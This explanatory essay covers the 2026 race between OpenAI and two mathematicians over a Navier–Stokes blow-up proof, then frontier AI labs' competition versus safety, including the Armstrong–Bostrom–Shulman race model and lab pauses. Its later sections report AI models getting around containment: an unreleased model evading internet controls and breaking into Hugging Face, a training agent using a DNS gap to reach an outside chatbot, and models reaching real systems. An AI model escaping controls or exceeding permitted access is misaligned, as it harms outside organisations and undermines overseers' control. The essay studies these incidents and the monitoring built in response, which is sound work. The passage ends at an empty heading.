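The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up. The evening before, two mathematicians had published closely related results, and one of them alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing of their work.

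A proof about fluids endangers nobody, unlike a bomb or an edited embryo, and computers had checked every step of these proofs. The race still did some harm, mostly to people who deserved credit for the ideas or wanted to understand them.

### Why an outside force matters

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some flow blows up, possibly while a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. A proof of C or D therefore solves the prize problem even if it doesn't settle whether a flow with no outside force can blow up.

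Most mathematicians avoided the route through an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who both work in Spain, had spent several years developing it. Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that their method repeatedly adds small, fine ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and they then amplify the next, finer set. But the method needed a rough force, and the prize requires a smooth one.

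### From 15 August to 8 September

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, extended this method with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration in which neither employer took part. On 15 August they obtained a proof of blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. A week later they confirmed the proof with Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. But the text, written by a language model, was almost unreadable, so they began rewriting it.

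OpenAI gives its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a powerful new model for four days, and they set it to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents at once, and these could run code, read saved web pages and message one another. Separate groups of agents worked on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

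Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that Euler flows can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof of blow-up with a smooth force. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

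Buckmaster had meanwhile heard the rumour from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in the UK. On 3 September, two days into OpenAI's run, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at the company to explain that the project was not Anthropic's and that a paper would appear soon. The mathematician offered computing power and asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI asked for a meeting on 4 September, before it had a proof, but they did not speak until 6 September.

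OpenAI mentions only the later contact. It says it approached the pair once Lean had checked its proof, because the rumour had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to publish at the same time and to recognise their priority, and then learned that they had solved only the Euler problem with a force. The talks failed. Buckmaster and Alpöge published on 7 September, with Lean proofs of blow-up for the Euler equations and two related sets of equations, and Buckmaster made the talks public. OpenAI published its own proof, with a Lean version, the next day.

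### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that a rumour connected with the pair's work set off OpenAI's effort. They disagree about how much OpenAI learned from it.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of the pair's progress and then adopted the same method. The main evidence is OpenAI's use of an outside force. Live Science quotes Buckmaster as saying that "almost nobody else I know of was working on it". Buckmaster also asked whether the new model had been trained on the drafts that the pair had put into Codex and reports getting no answer, but does not claim to know that OpenAI used them.

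OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." The company wrote in its announcement that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That would cover the breakthrough in August but not the earlier months of the project.

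OpenAI's choice of method is fairly weak evidence of a leak. The official problem allows a force, and OpenAI tried every version of the problem. Its agents could also read material saved from the internet, where Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was available. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on that work, which would explain why their methods look alike even if nothing leaked.

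The timing is harder to judge. OpenAI says that it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its agents had solved the Euler problem. But by 6 September it also believed, from the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. If it already believed this several days earlier, the rumour may have influenced its choice of problem as well as prompting the run. The records could settle this. A blog post called *A Modest Proposal* argues that mathematicians should demand to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, and what prompts it gave and when. OpenAI says that it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

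The two sides also differ over authorship. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off the Navier–Stokes result because Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. By this account, OpenAI proposed that Buckmaster alone write the paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found the proof. Buckmaster refused and threatened to go public, and says the answer was "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI's announcement describes the offer of a joint announcement but not who would have signed the paper. The alleged proposal would be in tension with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which holds that claiming human authorship for an AI system's proof is a misrepresentation.

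The published accounts now agree that people worked on the problem along with the model. Buckmaster complained of hearing at first that the model had simply been given the problem statement, when a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI's announcement describes people choosing easier problems, moving agents around and passing ideas between groups.

OpenAI has recognised the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force, and the pair have not claimed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Many mathematicians care more about where the idea came from than about either date. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Even when a problem has a precise criterion for being solved, colleagues can decide that the first to solve it did not contribute the most.

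### Proofs that are right but hard to read

Leading journals published Pauling's incorrect model of DNA and Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception, which other scientists could not reproduce. Lean makes such errors much less likely in mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a small program checks the proof against the stated theorem in the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the problem they care about, but that is far less work than checking a hundred pages of argument.

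Lean therefore removes most of the reliability risk quickly enough to be useful in a race. Buckmaster and Alpöge waited for the check even under pressure. They believed they had also proved blow-up for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker viscosity, but they held the result back because Lean had not finished checking the proof.

They gave up readability instead. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks turning the AI-generated proofs into proper papers, and apologised for the Euler paper in particular. Tao also reports that outside events made them publish far earlier than planned. In Hill and Stein's model, the danger of coming second makes scientists stop improving their work sooner. The same seems to have happened here, except that the pair had already made sure of correctness, the most important part of quality. Haste affected the explanation and possibly the credit given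 to earlier work.

On 3 September, before either side had published, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and cannot do. He saw its value in the new ideas that mathematicians would need to solve it, and feared that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

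An unreadable proof can still be rewritten, so the loss need not be permanent. But whoever rewrites it comes second, and under the priority rule, explaining another team's proof earns as little credit as repeating another team's experiment. Some of the same people did return to the subject. On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof that Euler flows can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI had announced a result of this kind in September, so part of the new paper's contribution was to make such a proof understandable.

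On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that Navier–Stokes flows can also blow up with no outside force, which settles the question the prize-winning statement had left open. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, judges the general strategy clear but the paper not yet professionally written. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean.

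Two of these three results appeared without a finished explanation, and Tao mentions no outside pressure this time, so pressure from OpenAI may be only part of the reason for the poor papers in September. Once Lean has accepted a proof, researchers risk little embarrassment by publishing it at once, and they may expect others to help explain it.

The race did not bring the answer much sooner, since OpenAI's proof came only a little over ten weeks before the pair's stronger one. If Tao is right about the problem's practical value, those ten weeks made very little difference to anyone who uses the equations. OpenAI says it published the proof to report how fast its models are improving, and the proof is strong evidence of that.

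### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in Tao 2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks. The medallists complain that solutions are often rushed out, with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

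Their argument also explains why the priority rule worked reasonably well in mathematics. Mathematicians could credit the first person with a proof because hardly anyone could find one without understanding something new, which made a proof a good proxy for understanding. If AI systems produce proofs that nobody yet understands, the rule rewards the first to publish even if they haven't supplied that understanding.

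Over 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The page also includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who expects the objections to look worse with time. He points out that mathematicians have changed their view of proof before, coming to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages and is too much for any one person to absorb fully. This is a good reply to the idea that one person must be able to grasp a whole proof. But the medallists object largely to the pace, and the classification took decades, which gave mathematicians time to absorb it as it grew.

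Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but doubts that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas as carefully as the declaration claims. Pachter also notes that the medallists themselves published in a hurry. Tao had admitted this and said he regretted that the matter seemed too urgent to allow time for wider consultation.

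### Agreeing to wait

The declaration calls for more time between finding a result and announcing it. AI companies had already argued in July 2025 about when to announce their results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony, with grades from former medallists it had recruited. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, with grades from the Olympiad's own coordinators.

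The scores were identical, so people compared the companies' conduct. The organisers had asked AI companies to delay announcing their results so that the students could enjoy their success. Some people involved in the Olympiad said the request was for a week, but OpenAI said an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointedly said that his company had respected the organisers' request and had received permission before announcing.

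OpenAI gained two days of attention and lost some goodwill. Waiting would not have held back mathematics, because the problems already had known solutions. A delay in September 2026 would have had a clearer benefit, because it would have given Buckmaster and Alpöge time to write readable papers. But there was no organiser to request a delay and no closing ceremony to mark when it should end, and neither side could be sure that others would wait.

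Companies can also announce a result long before they explain how they got it. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, and Scientific American reports that more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods. OpenAI disclosed more in the Navier–Stokes case. It published the proof at once and described how it had organised the agents, but other researchers could not use the model that produced the proof.

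OpenAI later changed how it releases results. In early October it released hundreds of papers at once, and mathematicians struggled to deal with them. On 26 October it published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study three new results.

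Experts advised OpenAI to release each of its three results differently, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. OpenAI published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and left mathematicians to organise themselves. It would set up an outside group to interpret its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow some computations must be. It withheld a result on the theory of the strong nuclear force until outside physicists had decided how to release it.

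This partly addresses the medallists' complaint, because someone is now responsible for explaining each result. It does less about priority, because OpenAI still announces first while others do the slower work. It claimed the physics result before anyone could read the argument. Researchers who spoke to The Verge were excited by the discoveries but irritated that OpenAI had chosen the experts who would manage the process.

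### When a rumour can start a race

The rumour of 1 September was apparently wrong about Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not solved, but it was still useful because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind. Such a rumour can make an attempt worth funding even if it contains no mathematical ideas. As an invented example, suppose that a run costs $5 million. A laboratory that gives it a 2% chance of success should pay for it only if success is worth at least $250 million. If a rumour raises that estimate to 25%, success need be worth only $20 million.

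The $1 million prize would not have covered OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". This looks like rivalry over reputation, although a reputation for having the best model also brings in customers.

Such rumours are more dangerous to whoever is ahead when rivals can work quickly. Buckmaster and Alpöge published 23 days after they had the Euler result. OpenAI needed about four and a half days to find its Navier–Stokes proof and check it in Lean, so it could have completed five such runs while the two were rewriting. A team that spent a month on a clear explanation used to be able to assume that few rivals would catch up, but it can no longer assume this after word gets out.

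Close finishes can also happen without a rumour. On the night that the pair published, a third team released a promising computer simulation of Euler blow-up without a force, though it lacked a rigorous proof. Tao (2026) called the timing sheer coincidence. If several groups are this close, coming first by a few days is weak evidence of who contributed most, and may mainly reflect who had more computing power.

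Careful teams might gain some protection by depositing a sealed, dated Lean file, much as Joliot's group did with its fission work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean proof on 22 August, and a sealed copy would have shown what they knew by then. It would not have stopped OpenAI from solving a harder problem first, however, and it would help only if colleagues gave the sealed date as much weight as the public one.

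The other defence is secrecy, which harms everyone. Mills points out that the dispute raises doubts about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI's denials may well be true, but mathematicians cannot verify them or judge the risk in any other way. Researchers who fear that a company will compete with them may stop using its best models, or stop telling colleagues what they are working on. Mathematicians would then have fewer of the early conversations in which they find mistakes and share ideas, even if no company ever looked at anyone's drafts.

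## Speed and caution at frontier AI laboratories

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, compete to prove famous theorems. Some of their models have also broken into other organisations' computers. If racing makes these companies careless, outsiders will suffer much of the harm.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability between 0 and *m* at random, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

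A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams have the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*m*. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* × *ε*/*m* on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

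*s* = *m*/(*ne*), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

For example, two teams might both have a safety level of 0.8, with *m* and *e* equal to 1. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 then gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so both cut. At 0.3, the same cut gains only 0.003, because winning is worth little with an AI that will probably fail. The teams settle at 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would settle at 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. Halving *e* lowers the chance of disaster to 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

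The race leaves the teams worse off. With *m* and *e* at 1, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But if both did, either team would gain by cutting its own safety a little.

Armstrong and colleagues don't specify why a team minds losing. Profit, patriotism, distrust of a rival's values and the wish for credit could all raise *e*. However, *e* measures how bad a team considers losing relative to a disaster, so prestige can make it large only if the team cares fairly little about disaster. Rivalry for credit is therefore most dangerous when other people would suffer most of the harm. In an invented example, coming first brings a team fame worth 10 and a disaster would do 1,000 worth of harm. A team that counts all the harm has an *e* of about 0.01, and five such teams would choose complete safety if *m* is 1. A team that counts only 1% of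 the harm, because the rest falls on strangers, has an *e* of 0.5, and five such teams would face a 60% chance of disaster.

### Why information can make the race more dangerous

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. In the other, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. The second team could overtake it only by being at least Δ less safe, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*, so a narrower lead results in a more dangerous AI. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *m* is 1.

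| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams know more, but they note an exception, shown in the last two columns. When teams mind losing less and capability matters little, they may be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can also reduce it. If teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

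Real laboratories probably most resemble the last row of the table, because they can test one another's released models. But they know less about unreleased models, and a rumour can make a rival seem closer than it is.

### What later models add

In the model, the first AI ends the race, teams choose their safety level once, and precautions always slow them down. The last assumption is doubtful. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions, and precautions can prevent accidents that would stop development for weeks.

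Carelessness may also be discovered before the race ends, as in the repeated race of *To regulate or not* (2019). In an invented example, two teams share a market worth $12 million a round in proportion to their speed. Skipping safety doubles a team's speed, and precautions cost $1 million. Two careful teams earn $5 million each. A team that skips safety against a careful rival earns $8 million, or nothing if customers find out and abandon it, so skipping safety pays only if the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. If the rival skips safety too, the limit drops to about 21%, because a careful team takes the whole market when customers abandon its rival. The example leaves out any final prize, which would make speed more attractive.

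*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to companies that promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. Such a promise makes losing the race less bad, but it weakens only the financial reason for wanting to win, because a company that shares its profits is still the only one that came first.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two competing firms would do this. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and a catastrophe becomes more likely the further the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.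 Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Funding more safety research may therefore not be enough to prevent a race.

### An experiment with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who raced for money in pairs, as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The leader at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, and this risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

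The prize gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 units, despite a 10% chance of losing everything. If each chose Unsafe once, in different rounds, they would tie and could expect only 54 units each.

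Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis, the researchers found that players tended to copy their rivals. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

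The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

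Every player in the AI race experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people are more careful without one. Tiokhin and Derex's tile-guessing experiment could, because some of its players worked alone. Players in the AI race also risked only their own winnings. They could win cash but not credit, so the experiment shows how people respond to a cash prize, not to prestige. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that frontier models playing a similar game follow more extreme policies than people do, which makes language models poor substitutes for human players in this kind of research.

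### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

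Some safety documents also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and a model card in August. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, but outsiders could not check the companies' work before the public began using the models.

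OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models within two weeks in November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT because Google was catching up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. This is good evidence that a rival's success speeds up work, though mainly work on a commercial product. It doesn't show that OpenAI skipped safety checks to move faster.

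### What the rules allow if a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, ties precautions to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

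The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had gone further and dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping would not help while competitors continued.

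The reasoning resembles that of the physicists in 1939, who saw little point in withholding their papers once another laboratory had refused. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, protecting a second one prevents less harm. But two dangerous models can do more harm than one, since they may have different strengths and reach different users. The company that wants to release its model is also the one that judges whether the added risk is small. And if every laboratory had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

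In 2026 OpenAI instead tightened its requirements, after its own models had caused trouble.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then saw signs that its next major model, Astra, might be even better at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out "Critical" abilities and was slowing its work on the model.

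On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both developments as reasons for more caution. The company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

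These measures didn't delay Astra for long. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and launched the model within days. Altman had said that the August pause would affect later releases more than the next one.

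The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to Beijing Business Today, it also abandoned the agent's training run and planned to start a new one.

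OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. It divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by staff and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Risk rises sharply when staff start using a model, because it can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

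The reviews are still mostly internal. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that laboratories should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, the detailed evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as a goal. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

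Anthropic slowed some of its work too. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. Beijing Business Today reports that the company moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training. In October, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

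The pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always displace caution, and they probably involved some sacrifice. Yicai reports that some OpenAI investors were already disappointed because second-quarter revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. But outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that went badly, as some online commenters pointed out, according to Yicai. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September for this reason. A company short of computing power may give up less by pausing some of its training.

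The pauses lasted from eleven days to a few weeks, apart from the largest run, and each followed an incident or a worrying test. They show that a laboratory can stop once danger is visible, but it's less clear that one would stop before a danger appeared while its rivals continued.

### Trying to slow down together

Altman publicly supported Amodei's call for slower development and told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, laboratories would measure their progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each agreed level of capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going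 further.

OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Szilard faced the same problem with the physicists of 1939. The problem is harder to solve for AI than for mirror bacteria because several laboratories already have advanced models and paying customers, whereas nobody was close to making mirror bacteria. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will easily agree on how to slow down.

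Publishing perplexity scores could do harm if laboratories then fail to agree on limits. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger in a model where teams cannot make agreements, and where learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety. If laboratories do agree on limits, the scores would let each one check that the others are keeping their word.

### Three dismissals

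On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

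The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

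Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to improve safety. OpenAI's decision to let METR work inside the company five weeks later counts against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out. Still, employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about problems that outside assessors wouldn't think to look for.

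If the researchers are right, the case is evidence that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Neither account contains any sign that the company was protecting its scientific credit.

### What AI researchers say about being first

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and company president Greg Brockman write that they look at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. They don't list scientific credit, but few executives would mention it in a public statement about safety. Other people in the field have discussed it more frankly.

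In *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book that is partly a memoir, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman lists ego among the forces driving AI, alongside profit, national rivalry, open research and the wish to solve the world's problems. He writes that scientists and technologists crave status and want others to recognise them as first. This is an insider's general impression, and he doesn't try to measure how much ego matters.

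Other statements point to the pleasure of discovery. In 2015 Bostrom, a co-creator of the race model, asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research although he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker. This isn't quite the same as wanting credit, since someone could enjoy a discovery that nobody else ever heard about. But either motive gives a researcher a reason to make a discovery before anyone else does.

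AI researchers care about who gets credit for past discoveries. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did important early work on neural networks, has argued for years that Hinton and others received credit that belonged to earlier researchers. He repeated the complaint when Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Like the disputes Merton studied, this one provides little evidence of how careful anyone was during the research.

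Court records contain less guarded statements. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman argued that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The case also revealed private notes in which Brockman wondered what it would take to make $1 billion. These documents aren't a fair sample, because lawyers chose them to help their side, but they do show both mistrust of a rival and a desire for money among OpenAI's founders.

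Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. This belief can make a team less careful. In the 2013 model with two teams and *m* equal to 1, suppose that a team doesn't care who wins and has a safety level of 0.9, but thinks its rival's is 0.5. Its chance of winning is 18%. Cutting its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by about 0.6 percentage points, and each added win replaces a 50% chance of a good outcome with nearly 90%. The added wins raise the overall chance of a good outcome by about 0.24 percentage points, while the lower safety of the wins it already expected reduces it by 0.18. A team with no wish for fame or profit would therefore still cut its safety, and if it were wrong about its rival, it would have added to the danger for nothing.

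The motives are often mixed, even in one person's explanation. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. He thought his best people had stayed because OpenAI was more likely to achieve superintelligence and might also become the more valuable company. A researcher who stayed for those reasons might want to be first, to be rich or to work on something important. Surveys could help separate these motives, but the large surveys of AI researchers have mostly focused on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

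### Credit when laboratories stop publishing

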